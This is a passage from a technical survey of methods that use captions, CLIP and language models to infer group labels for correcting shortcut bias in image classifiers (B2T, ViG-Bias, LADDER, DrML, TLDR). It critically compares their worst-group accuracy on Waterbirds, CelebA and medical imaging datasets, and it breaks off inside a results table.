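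The keyword search gives similar results when the captioning or scoring model changes. Five captioning models all produced "man" for CelebA and "forest" and "beach" for Waterbirds, and three other scoring models also ranked "man" above "player", "face" and "actress". However, the cut-off of 1.0 does not suit every scoring model, since "face" scores 1.46 with BLIP-2 and would pass. A useless keyword may do little harm, as adding "face" to "man" lowered GroupDRO's WGA only from 90.4% to 90.0%, less than the variation between runs.

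The choice of captioner matters more outside everyday photographs. On chest X-rays, ClipCap produced descriptions such as "broken nose", and on satellite images it produced "city from the air". Kim and colleagues conclude that such domains need their own captioning models.

### How well inferred labels match the true ones

Kim and colleagues tested the labels on three minority groups: blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They compared B2T with three other ways of finding these images. JTT uses the ERM network's confidence, Domino clusters CLIP embeddings together with the classifier's errors, and Failure Direction fits a linear classifier in CLIP's space that separates right from wrong predictions. They measured how well each method ranked the minority group's images above the rest of the class, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). B2T scored well above all three on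 every group, and they call its performance near-optimal.

A second comparison is less favourable to B2T. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of each method's ten top-ranked images that belonged to the minority group. On Waterbirds, B2T reached 92% and Domino 90%. On CelebA, B2T reached only 64%, against 87% for Domino and 100% for FACTS, which first makes the classifier more biased so that the minority images stand out. The two comparisons can disagree because the first covers the whole ranking and the second only its top. But a near-perfect ranking should not have the wrong images in a third of its top ten, so the two papers probably ran B2T differently.

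Neither measure gives the error rate of the labels that GroupDRO receives, since GroupDRO needs a yes-or-no label for each image. For comparison, *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) trained a predictor on annotated validation data and got 97.7% of CelebA genders and 94.8% of Waterbirds backgrounds right. If CLIP also reached 97.7% on gender and had the same error rate for men and women, the inferred group of blond men would contain 1,355 of the 1,387 blond men and 526 of the 22,880 blond women, so 28% of the group would be women.

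Finding the keyword is much easier than labelling the images. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, show why with a simple noise model. Their method looks for properties that a vision-language model favours when it retrieves images. It captions each image, extracts the objects and descriptions that the caption mentions, and counts how often each occurs. Suppose the captioner mentions a property in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. If the true share of images with the property is $p$, the expected share of captions that mention it is $\beta + (\alpha - \beta)p$. The difference between two sets of images is then

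$$\Delta_{\mathrm{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{true}},$$

so the direction of the difference survives as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

B2T's search also compares two sets of images, here the blond images that the model misclassifies and those it classifies correctly. If the 38.2% accuracy applies to the 182 blond men in the validation set, men make up about 26% of the first set and 3% of the second. A captioner with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$ would mention a man in about 27% of the captions in the first set and 7% in the second, so the keyword would still stand out clearly. With the same error rates on the training set, however, the group labeled "blond men" would contain about 1,250 men and 1,140 women.

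Parent and colleagues also compared caption-derived labels with true ones for types of jewellery and for happy faces. The two sets of labels had closely matching frequencies for all three captioning models (BLIP, LLaVA and Qwen). This is good evidence for the search step but weak evidence for labelling, because misses and false alarms can cancel out when only frequencies are compared.

Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for single images in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* They asked three open vision-language models, with 4 to 11 billion parameters, whether each of 67 attributes appeared in each of 8,000 photographs. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on images with and without the attribute, was above 75% for most attributes and models. The models rarely missed an attribute that human annotators had marked, but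 they often reported attributes that the annotators had not marked.

Hrynenko and colleagues re-examined some of those extra reports, using 50 images per attribute in which all three models reported something that the original annotator had not marked. The models were right in 64% of these cases for age group, but only 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender, which here means that a person's gender is visible, not whether the person is a man. Many errors involved statues, drawings and dolls, which matter little on CelebA. The tendency to over-report would still matter there, because false alarms from a large group contaminate a small one.

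A labeller can also share the classifier's bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used three multimodal models to label gender in 3 million image regions. The models' agreement was substantial but not perfect, and the paper recommends a consensus of several models because a single model may rely on spurious correlations. On CelebA, a labeller that takes blond hair as a sign of a woman would put blond men in the majority group, where GroupDRO gives them no extra weight.

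### Inferred labels against annotated labels

The table below shows Kim and colleagues' main comparison. LfF trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for that network. GEORGE clusters the features within each class and treats the clusters as groups. All rows except B2T's come from the Correct-N-Contrast paper.

| Method | Waterbirds WGA | Waterbirds mean | CelebA WGA | CelebA mean |
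|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 62.6% ± 0.3 | 97.3% | 47.7% ± 2.1 | 94.9% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% ± 2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% ± 1.9 | 94.6% |
| JTT | 83.8% ± 1.2 | 89.3% | 81.5% ± 1.7 | 88.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% ± 0.3 | 90.9% | 88.8% ± 0.9 | 89.9% |
| GroupDRO, B2T labels | 90.7% ± 0.3 | 92.1% | 90.4% ± 0.9 | 93.2% |
| GroupDRO, true labels | 89.9% ± 1.3 | 91.5% | 90.0% ± 1.5 | 93.3% |

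B2T beats JTT in worst-group accuracy by about seven points on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA, far more than the variation between runs. It leads Correct-N-Contrast by about two points on each dataset, but its mean accuracy on CelebA is also clearly higher. So naming the property and labelling every image by it seems to work better than relying on the first network's errors.

The inferred labels also did better than the true ones, by 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. Kim and colleagues suggest that the true labels may be noisy, but the result hardly needs an explanation, because the variation between GroupDRO runs with true labels is larger, at 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. The CelebA lead is also smaller than the effect of correctly classifying one more of the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set.

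The two GroupDRO rows also come from different experiments, and GroupDRO's results with true labels vary a lot between papers. Liu and colleagues quote 91.4% on Waterbirds, which is above B2T's figure. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* reports only 83% and 80%, and attributes the difference from the original results to how it samples batches. A fair test would therefore train GroupDRO on both sets of labels with the same code and tuning.

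Annotation noise is a possible explanation on CelebA but an unlikely one on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues chose the Waterbirds backgrounds when they built the images, so no annotator judged them. A few of these labels could still mislead, since a photograph of a lake may show mostly trees, but this would not be annotator error.

CelebA's gender labels came from a professional labelling company. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) notes that the dataset's documentation gives little detail about who assigned them or how ambiguous cases were settled. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people check a sample, and they judged that 4.2% of the images marked male and 0.18% of those marked not male were mislabelled.

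Even a 4.2% error rate could matter for a small group. At that rate, about 2,870 of the 68,261 training images marked male would really show women. If 24% of those women were blond, like the other women in the dataset, about 690 of the 1,387 images of "blond men" would show women.

This estimate is probably too high. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and the gender label differed in only 12 of them. At the estimated error rate, roughly 170 pairs would differ if the errors were independent. The labelling company may have made the same mistake on both copies, or the checkers, who saw only cropped images, may have misjudged some faces.

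Wrong labels would also have to hurt the GroupDRO run with annotated groups more than they hurt its test score. The annotations also define the test groups, so that run optimises for the same groups on which Kim and colleagues evaluate it. Hair colour is in any case a noisier label than gender, since Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on blond hair in 101 of 1,000 images and on gender in 23. B2T does not correct errors in hair colour, because it takes the class labels as given.

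Inferred groups can outperform true ones even without captions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) gives each image a probability of belonging to each group instead of a fixed label, and reports a WGA 1.3 points above GroupDRO's on CelebA. One possible reason is that an image near the border between two groups should count partly towards both. B2T assigns each image to one group, so partial membership could explain its lead only if the images CLIP classifies as men happened to match the ones that are hard for the classifier.

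Kim and colleagues' own results on a third dataset, MetaShift, also count against a real advantage. They used one version with photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors, and another with ten classes. A lower minority weight $p$ means a stronger bias.

| Classes | Minority weight $p$ | ERM | GroupDRO, B2T labels | GroupDRO, true labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
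| 2 | 6% | 47.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 12% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 6% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 1% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 66.3% |

True labels did better in five of the six settings, usually by about a point. These results and those from the first two datasets most likely mean that B2T's labels are nearly as good as annotated ones, but no better, for GroupDRO on photographs of everyday subjects.

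### Captioning only what the classifier looks at

Marani and colleagues tried to improve the keywords by hiding the parts of each image that the classifier does not use. Their method, ViG-Bias, uses GradCAM, which computes a heatmap of the regions that raise a class's score. They keep the regions where the heatmap exceeds a threshold, blank out the rest and caption what remains. The other steps are the same as in B2T.

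The idea depends on biased classifiers focusing on the spurious feature. To check this on CelebA, Marani and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline the hair and face in each image and measured how much each overlapped with the heatmap. In images that break the correlation, the heatmap overlapped much more with the face than with the hair. The masks raised the share of correct images in B2T's top ten from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA.

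They then trained GroupDRO on CelebA with each set of labels. WGA was 88.4% with the true groups, 87.8% with B2T's labels and 91.0% with the labels from the masked images. B2T's labels did slightly worse than the true ones in this replication, which supports the view that their earlier lead came from chance or tuning.

The masked version beats true labels by more, 2.6 points, but Marani and colleagues don't report variation between runs. Their B2T result is also 2.6 points below the one Kim and colleagues published, so two runs of the same method can differ by this much. It also isn't obvious how the masks would help so much, since B2T already finds "man" without them and the masks affect the labels only through the words that go into the prompts.

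ViG-Bias can only find spurious features confined to a particular region of the image. Marani and colleagues say it would miss differences in overall brightness between scanners, which could rule out some medical uses.

### The missing last-layer refit

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Marani and colleagues report refitting only the last layer with their inferred labels, and Parent and colleagues do not retrain an image classifier at all. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) compares published figures in which GroupDRO and DFR nearly tie when given true labels, but these figures don't show which method is more robust to CLIP's mistakes. LADDER, the next case, does refit the last layer on language-inferred groups, but it gets them from a language model's hypotheses, so its labels differ from B2T's.

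The experiment would be simple to run. CLIP would label the 19,867 CelebA validation images using the same prompts, and DFR would draw its balanced subsets from the inferred groups. If CLIP were right about gender 97.7% of the time, the inferred group of blond men would have about 178 men and 66 women. DFR would fit its new layer to a few hundred images per group, while GroupDRO would train on about 1,900 inferred blond men along with the rest of the training set. Both methods would have to use the same ERM network, prompts and validation labels, and the test would have to report the label error rate in each group as well as WGA.

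## Language-model hypotheses as group labels for the last layer

LADDER, introduced by Ghosh, Wang and Batmanghelich (2024), uses language to label the held-out images and refits only the last layer, as DFR does with annotated groups. A later revision of the paper added a dataset and changed some of the results.

One of their classifiers detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in the NIH's collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. It uses the chest tube, or drain, as a shortcut, as in Izmailov and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Among patients with a collapsed lung, it detected the condition in about 98% of those with a tube and 31% of those without one. Most patients without a tube have not yet had treatment, so the classifier often misses the patients whom a diagnosis would help most.

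### From errors to hypotheses

LADDER starts from a classifier trained by ERM and the frozen features $z$ that it computes for each image. To compare these features with text, LADDER maps them into the embedding space of a vision-language model, which is CLIP for photographs and CXR-CLIP, a version trained on X-rays and their reports, for chest X-rays. The map is $\pi(z) = W^\top z + b$, fitted on the training images so that it lands close to the vision-language model's own embedding of each image:

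$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert W^\top z_i + b - f_{\mathrm{image}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Domino, by contrast, embeds the image directly. The projection can contain only what the classifier has computed from the image, so a property the classifier ignores should not appear in it.

LADDER then takes one class at a time and subtracts the mean projection of the wrongly classified held-out images from that of the correctly classified ones:

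$$\Delta_y = \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_{\hat y = y} \pi(z) \;-\; \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_{\hat y \neq y} \pi(z).$$

Suppose 60% of the patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. At the accuracies above, tubes appear in 83% of the X-rays that the classifier gets right and 4% of those it gets wrong. If nothing else differs between the two sets, $\Delta_y$ is 78% of the vector from the mean embedding of patients without a tube to that of patients with one.

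LADDER then ranks the sentences in a text collection by their dot product with $\Delta_y$ and keeps the highest. For chest X-rays, the sentences come from radiology reports, which need not belong to the same patients. B2T captions the images that the classifier gets wrong, but here those images share the absence of something, such as a tube, which captions rarely mention. LADDER instead searches for what the correctly classified images share.

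A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives these sentences with the name of the task and the type of image, but no images. Ghosh and colleagues kept words such as "tube" and "water" out of the instructions to avoid giving away the answer. The model returns a list of hypotheses, each naming an attribute towards which the classifier may be biased, and five sentences for testing each hypothesis.

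For pneumothorax (collapsed lung), the three hypotheses closest to the known shortcut were the presence of chest tubes, a loculated pneumothorax (air trapped in a pocket), and the size and extent of the pneumothorax. Only the chest tubes are a spurious feature. The other two describe the disease itself and probably came up because large pneumothoraces are easier to see. The hypotheses for landbirds include the colour yellow, which belongs to the bird and not the background. Ghosh and colleagues expect experts such as clinicians to check the hypotheses before anyone acts on them.

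### Scores, balanced sets and heads

For each hypothesis $H$, LADDER averages the text embeddings of the five test sentences into one vector $t_H$ and scores every held-out image against it:

$$s_H(x) = \langle \pi(z), t_H \rangle = (W t_H)^\top z + b^\top t_H .$$

An image counts as showing the attribute if its score is above 0.5. Raw CLIP similarities have to be rescaled before this threshold can separate images with the attribute from those without it, because even matching images and captions have low similarity. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, found that the unit-length embeddings of an image and its own caption are typically 1.18 apart, a cosine similarity of only 0.30.

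In the second form of the equation, the score is a linear function of the frozen features, so the group label is the output of a linear classifier on the same features that the new last layer will use. B2T instead applies CLIP to the image itself. If the network does not encode tubes, LADDER cannot label them, but the old last layer cannot have relied on them either. A bigger risk is that the score mixes attributes. If the network's features for seabirds resemble what CLIP associates with the ocean, a gull in a forest may get the label "ocean", and the labels will be wrong more often in one class than the other.

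Class and label together define four groups per hypothesis, such as healthy patients with a tube. For each hypothesis, LADDER draws a balanced set from these groups and fits a separate new last layer, or head, to it. According to *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, a variant that reweights the examples did worse than balancing.

Balancing the classes among X-rays with and without tubes requires healthy patients who have a tube, and Izmailov and colleagues' X-rays included none. Ghosh and colleagues annotated the tubes differently, but if healthy patients with tubes are rare, most X-rays in the group "healthy, with tube" will show something that only resembles a tube. This may do little harm, because once both classes are equally common on each side of the threshold, which side an image falls on gives no information about the disease, whether or not the tubes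 are real.

At test time, LADDER uses the head whose hypothesis best matches the image:

$$H^*(x) = \arg\max_H\, s_H(x), \qquad \hat y = g_{H^*(x)}(z),$$

where $g_H$ is the head for hypothesis $H$. This rule seems to work against the patients it should help. Suppose there are two heads, one balanced on chest tubes and one on the size of the pneumothorax. A patient with a tube scores 0.8 on tubes and 0.6 on size, so the tube head makes the prediction. A patient without a tube scores 0.1 and 0.6, and gets the size head. That head comes from data in which tubes may still go with the disease, so it can still treat a missing tube as a sign of health.

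The problem is smaller on Waterbirds, because the hypotheses for the two classes cover both backgrounds. A waterbird in a forest matches the landbird hypothesis "bamboo forest", so the head balanced on that hypothesis should ignore the background too. For the medical datasets, the instructions limit the language model to patients with the disease, so the hypotheses describe what those patients have in common.

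The 2024 version also described two ways to use a single head. One balances the data on the hypothesis closest to a group the user names. The other tunes the head on each hypothesis in turn, which risks forgetting the earlier ones.

### Results on five datasets

The comparison covers Waterbirds, CelebA, the NIH X-rays and two mammogram datasets. In RSNA-Mammo the task is to detect cancer, and in VinDr-Mammo it is to detect findings that radiologists rated as suspicious. Calcifications, small calcium deposits in the breast, are the shortcut in both. The network is an EfficientNet-B5 for the mammograms and a ResNet-50 for the other datasets.

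| Method | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA | NIH WGA | RSNA WGA | VinDr WGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 69.1% ± 1.2 | 62.2% ± 1.5 | 60.3% ± 0.0 | 69.8% ± 0.0 | 45.6% ± 0.0 |
| JTT | 84.5% ± 0.3 | 87.2% ± 7.5 | 70.4% ± 0.0 | 68.5% ± 0.0 | 66.1% ± 0.0 |
| GroupDRO | 87.1% ± 1.3 | 88.1% ± 0.7 | 71.1% ± 0.0 | 72.3% ± 0.0 | 67.1% ± 0.0 |
| DFR | 88.2% ± 0.3 | 87.1% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 0.0 | 71.2% ± 0.0 | 68.1% ± 0.0 |
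| LADDER | 91.4% ± 0.8 | 88.9% ± 0.4 | 76.2% ± 0.0 | 76.4% ± 0.0 | 82.5% ± 0.0 |
| LADDER's lead over DFR, in points | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 14.4 |

Ghosh and colleagues give the leads as percentages of DFR's figure, which makes them look larger than they would in percentage points. The 21.1% lead on VinDr is 14.4 percentage points, and the 7.3% lead on RSNA is 5.2.

With a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50, LADDER's lead over DFR grew to 8.3 points on Waterbirds (84.5% against 76.2%) and 2.3 points on CelebA (83.4% against 81.1%). GroupDRO with the transformer reached only 53.1% on Waterbirds, barely above ERM's 51.2%.

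### Where the lead over DFR comes from

In the table, LADDER, which uses labels from a language model, has a higher WGA than DFR, which uses true labels. The labels may not explain this lead, because the methods also differ in the number of heads and the rule that chooses between them. In an appendix experiment that varied only the source of the labels, Ghosh and colleagues applied LADDER's retraining to groups found by Domino and FACTS, and LADDER's own groups gave a higher WGA. They did not run LADDER's heads and routing on true groups, or fit a single head to all the inferred ones, so some or all of the lead could come from using several heads.

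The baselines are also weak. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. LADDER's 91.4% and 88.9% are 1.5 points lower on Waterbirds and 0.6 points higher on CelebA, and they exactly match the figures Liu and colleagues give for GroupDRO. The 2024 version follows a benchmark set-up with annotated attributes for the validation data only, so its GroupDRO baseline cannot have trained on the true groups. It may have used the classes as groups, which would put it at a disadvantage.

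Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER uses no annotated attributes for the training or validation data. This is an advantage over DFR, as long as they also chose LADDER's settings without looking at the true WGA.

Waterbirds provides little evidence about whether the inferred group labels help, because LaBonte and colleagues got 92.6% worst-group accuracy there by balancing only the classes. CelebA is a better test, because class balancing got just 73.7% and SELF 83.9%. LADDER got 88.9% on CelebA, which is about as good as DFR with true group labels.

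The CelebA result is surprising, given that the three hypotheses closest to gender were a woman with long hair, a woman in a red dress, and a black jacket. Suppose every blond man and 10% of the blond women fall below the threshold for long hair. With 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women in the validation set, men would then be 39% of the group "blond, without long hair" and 19% of the blond class after balancing. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiment with different shares of blond men, a similar share gave a WGA of roughly 80%. LADDER's labels may therefore follow gender more closely than in this example, or using several heads may make up for the errors. The base network also started with a higher WGA, since ERM reached 62.2% here and between 44% and 48% in most other experiments.

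### The medical figures

Another problem is that the medical columns report WGA as the accuracy on one group chosen in advance, not the lowest accuracy of any group. This figure can hide a fall in another group's accuracy, as in Le and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment.

Ghosh and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve for these datasets instead of mean accuracy. It fell slightly with LADDER on all three. On VinDr, for example, it fell from 86.9% to 86.2%, while accuracy on the chosen group rose by 37 points. Lowering the threshold for predicting disease would have a similar effect, because it catches more of the sick patients and misclassifies more of the healthy ones but leaves the area under the curve unchanged. Balancing the classes lowers the threshold when disease is rare. DFR also balances the classes, so balancing can't easily explain LADDER's 14-point lead over DFR on VinDr,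 but it could explain much of the gain that both methods have over ERM.

The NIH figures are also hard to reconcile with the chest tube example. ERM's accuracy is 60.3% in the table but 31% for patients without a tube in the earlier analysis. The two figures probably come from different ways of selecting patients.

Nearly every medical result has a spread of ±0.0 over three random seeds, even for GroupDRO and JTT, which retrain the whole network. On the photographs, the same methods vary by 0.3 to 7.5 points. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the zeros, and the most likely reason is that each figure comes from a single run. RSNA-Mammo has 486 cancer cases, so its 10% test set should contain about 49. Even if all of them belonged to the chosen group, an accuracy of 76.4% would have a standard error of about six points, which is more than LADDER's lead over DFR on this dataset.

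The WGA of some baselines changed between the two versions of the paper, while their means and spreads stayed the same. For example, class-balanced loss, which gives small classes more weight, had a WGA on CelebA of 89.3% ± 0.5 in 2024, higher than LADDER's current figure, and 87.3% ± 0.5 after the revision. Three baselines on the NIH X-rays dropped by between two and eight points in the same way. The changes may correct typing errors, but they are as large as LADDER's leads on the photographs.

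### Changing the captions and the language model

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the sentences come from a captioning model. The figures in the main comparison match those for BLIP captions.

| Captioning model | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLIP | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| ClipCap | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 90.3% |

GPT-4o's captions gave the best result on both datasets, beating the next best by 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. The other three captioners had similar results on Waterbirds. The appendix text gives different figures for GPT-4o, 94.5% and 91.9%, and describes ClipCap as consistently the worst, although ClipCap beat BLIP and BLIP-2 on Waterbirds in the table. The text probably describes an earlier run.

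Ghosh and colleagues also compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B for writing the hypotheses. WGA was nearly identical on Waterbirds and CelebA, but GPT-4o and Gemini did somewhat better on medical images. The hypotheses from all four included oceans and boats for waterbirds and chest tubes for collapsed lung. A stronger language model would probably add little on these datasets because the retrieved sentences already mention the shortcut.

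LADDER does not require captions. On photographs, it did about as well when LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the correctly classified images and the language model worked from those descriptions. On chest X-rays, real reports worked better than descriptions from two specialized models. For mammograms, the text came from templates filled in with annotated findings from VinDr-Mammo, such as a mass in the right breast, so it depended on expert labelling. Ghosh and colleagues also tested LADDER on VinDr-Mammo, and in that test the labels and the images came from the same collection.

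The language model can also form hypotheses from patient records. Given the metadata of correctly classified cancer cases in RSNA-Mammo, it suggested age as a factor, and the classifier was 19.5 points more accurate for patients aged 70 and over than for younger ones. Grouping patients by recorded age would avoid the errors of CLIP scores.

Hypotheses about relations between objects are harder to turn into labels. Ghosh and colleagues pasted a yellow and a red box onto bird photographs and, for one class, usually put the yellow box on the left. The language model inferred from detailed captions that the position of the boxes mattered. But labeling the images would also require embeddings that distinguish left from right, and Zhang and colleagues say object orientation is hard to capture this way.

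### Two shortcuts at once

UrbanCars is a harder test because it has two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object in the picture correlate with the class. Balancing the groups on the background alone leaves the object as a shortcut, and the new last layer may rely on it even more. LADDER is meant to avoid this by training separate heads. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with Whac-A-Mole, which also trains several heads, each for a particular kind of change to the image, and selects one at test time.

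The table lists the change in accuracy when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong class. The number in brackets is the resulting accuracy, assuming each change is measured from the mean accuracy in the same row.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 96.4% | −15.3 (81.1%) | −11.2 (85.2%) | −69.2 (27.2%) |
| Whac-A-Mole | 95.2% | −2.4 (92.8%) | −2.9 (92.3%) | −5.8 (89.4%) |
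| LADDER | 92.2% | −1.1 (91.1%) | −1.6 (90.6%) | −3.8 (88.4%) |

Whac-A-Mole is one to two points more accurate than LADDER in every column, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude the opposite. LADDER's gaps are smaller, but it starts three points lower. Its advantage is that it doesn't need to be told how many shortcuts there are or what they look like, and it still raised accuracy from 27% to 88% when both shortcuts misled the classifier. This gain suggests that the routing rule did less harm here than the chest-tube example would imply, unless the held-out data already broke both correlations.

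### Comparison with full retraining on language labels

*DEXTER* (2025) and *UNBOX* (2026) also infer groups from language, but like B2T they retrain with a distributionally robust objective. *DEXTER* adjusts an image generator's prompt until the classifier assigns the generated images to a class with high confidence, then uses the prompt's words as keywords. *UNBOX* needs only the classifier's output probabilities. A vision-language model describes the generated images that strongly activate a class, and the most frequent descriptions, such as "branch" for landbirds, define the groups.

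| Method | What it retrains | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LADDER | last layer | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| B2T | whole network | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| *DEXTER* | whole network | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| *UNBOX* | whole network | 88.6% | 90.0% |

LADDER leads on Waterbirds, where the balanced validation set helps any last-layer method. On CelebA, all three methods that retrain the network beat LADDER by one to two and a half points. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different base networks, and LADDER's had a higher initial WGA on both datasets.

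Nobody seems to have independently rerun LADDER's retraining. *DEXTER* lists LADDER at 92.4% and 89.2%, with the same means and spreads as in Ghosh and colleagues' table, so the figures probably come from an earlier version of the LADDER paper. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses LADDER as a baseline for finding groups with many errors, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* cites LADDER without running it.

### Correcting a classifier with sentences

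Zhang and colleagues use text as training data instead of using it to label images. Their method, DrML, works on classifiers built on CLIP's image embeddings. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its space, but the difference between an image embedding $x$ and the embedding $t$ of its caption is roughly a constant vector $g$, perpendicular to the directions in which the embeddings vary. If the weights $w$ of a linear classifier are perpendicular to $g$ as well, then

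$$w^\top x = w^\top (t + g) = w^\top t,$$

and the classifier gives a sentence the same score as the image it describes. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for linear classifiers fitted with a regularized squared loss, if the gap is exactly constant and perpendicular. In practice it holds approximately. On a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, a linear classifier trained on images had a macro F1 score, which averages performance over the object types, of 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Subtracting the mean embedding of each kind of input raised the caption score to 61.7%.

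To find errors, DrML combines bird species and places into sentences and runs the classifier on them. This gave an estimated accuracy of 32.6% for waterbirds on land, compared with 32.3% on real images. To correct the errors, DrML continues training the classifier on sentences that describe the failing groups, without any new images.

| Group | Original | DrML | JTT | GroupDRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
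| waterbird, land | 32.3% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| landbird, water | 65.2% | 82.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| waterbird, water | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| landbird, land | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

DrML beats JTT on three groups, but on the worst group it is three points behind JTT and 18 behind GroupDRO. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless state that it outperforms JTT and does about as well as GroupDRO. Training on sentences alone, with no images at any stage, gave 56.4% accuracy on the worst group, almost the same as DrML.

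Unlike LADDER, DrML can cover a group missing from the held-out data, because someone only has to describe it. Someone can write a sentence about a healthy patient with a chest tube even if no such X-ray is available. However, DrML works only where sentences are good substitutes for images. On drawings of coloured shapes, DrML used sentences to predict 50% accuracy for pink triangles, a combination missing from the training data, but the classifier got 99% of the actual images right.

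## Last-layer methods on frozen vision-language models

DrML uses sentences to correct a classifier, but only one that already works on CLIP's embeddings. *TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2023) extended the idea to ordinary image classifiers such as a ResNet-50. Like DFR, it refits only the last layer on groups of equal size, but the groups consist of words instead of images. The user has to name the classes and the values of the spurious feature, such as "land" and "water", but does not need to find photographs of waterbirds on land.

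### Turning words into image features

An ordinary classifier's feature space differs from CLIP's. TLDR connects the two with a linear map $\Pi(z) = W^\top z + b$ from CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's features, while LADDER maps in the opposite direction. Both networks can embed the training images, so fitting the map requires no captions.

The map has to work on text, although it learns from images. With DrML's constant gap $g = z_I - z_T$ between the embeddings of an image and its caption,

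$$\Pi(z_T) = W^\top (z_I - g) + b = \Pi(z_I) - W^\top g .$$

The caption therefore lands in the same place as the image if $W^\top g = 0$. Park and colleagues estimate $g$ by averaging the gap over captioned everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and then fit the map by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) under this constraint. The solution has a closed form:

$$W^* = \tilde W - A^{-1} g\,\big(g^\top A^{-1} g\big)^{-1} g^\top \tilde W, \qquad A = X^\top X + \lambda I, \qquad \tilde W = A^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

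where the rows of $X$ are the CLIP embeddings of the training images, the rows of $Y$ are the classifier's features for the same images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\tilde W$ is the ordinary ridge solution. Multiplying $W^*$ by $g^\top$ on the left makes the two terms cancel, so the constraint holds exactly.

Across 10,000 COCO pairs, the individual gaps had an average cosine of 0.70 with the mean gap, an angle of about 45 degrees. The constraint removes the part they share and leaves the rest. The effect can be measured by squared distance in the classifier's feature space, divided by the squared length of the target. On Waterbirds, this distance was 0.35 between a projected caption and the features of its image, and 0.59 between two images of the same class. By this measure, a caption is a better substitute for a photograph than another photograph from the same class,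 but worse than the image's own CLIP embedding, which had a distance of 0.21.

GPT-3.5 supplies up to 200 words for each class and each background. TLDR keeps a word only if its CLIP text embedding is closest to its own category. For class words, the biased classifier must also assign the projected word to the right class. This second filter could work against the repair, because the biased layer may reject waterbird names that CLIP associates with land, and the remaining names would lean towards water.

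TLDR then pairs every class word with every background word and averages the two CLIP embeddings. In a two-dimensional plot, these averages kept the four groups apart, whereas embeddings of full sentences such as "a photo of a gull in the forest" overlapped between groups with the same kind of bird. If all 200 words in each list survived the filters, each group would have 40,000 pairs, compared with 133 images per group for DFR on Waterbirds, though the pairs would come from only a few hundred words. Averaging treats a scene as the sum of a bird and a background. This suits Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network processes the two largely separately, but it would suit a network with mixed features less well.

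### TLDR against methods with annotated images

The table gives WGA for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 figures for the other methods come from their original papers, while the ViT-B/16 figures come from a single set of experiments. SpuCoAnimals has four classes of birds and dogs, each with its own misleading background.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | ViT-B/16, CelebA | ViT-B/16, SpuCoAnimals |
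|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 29.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 90.1% | 72.3% | 36.5% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 81.9% | 85.4% | 21.5% |
| SELF | 92.0% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 75.8% | 5.9% |
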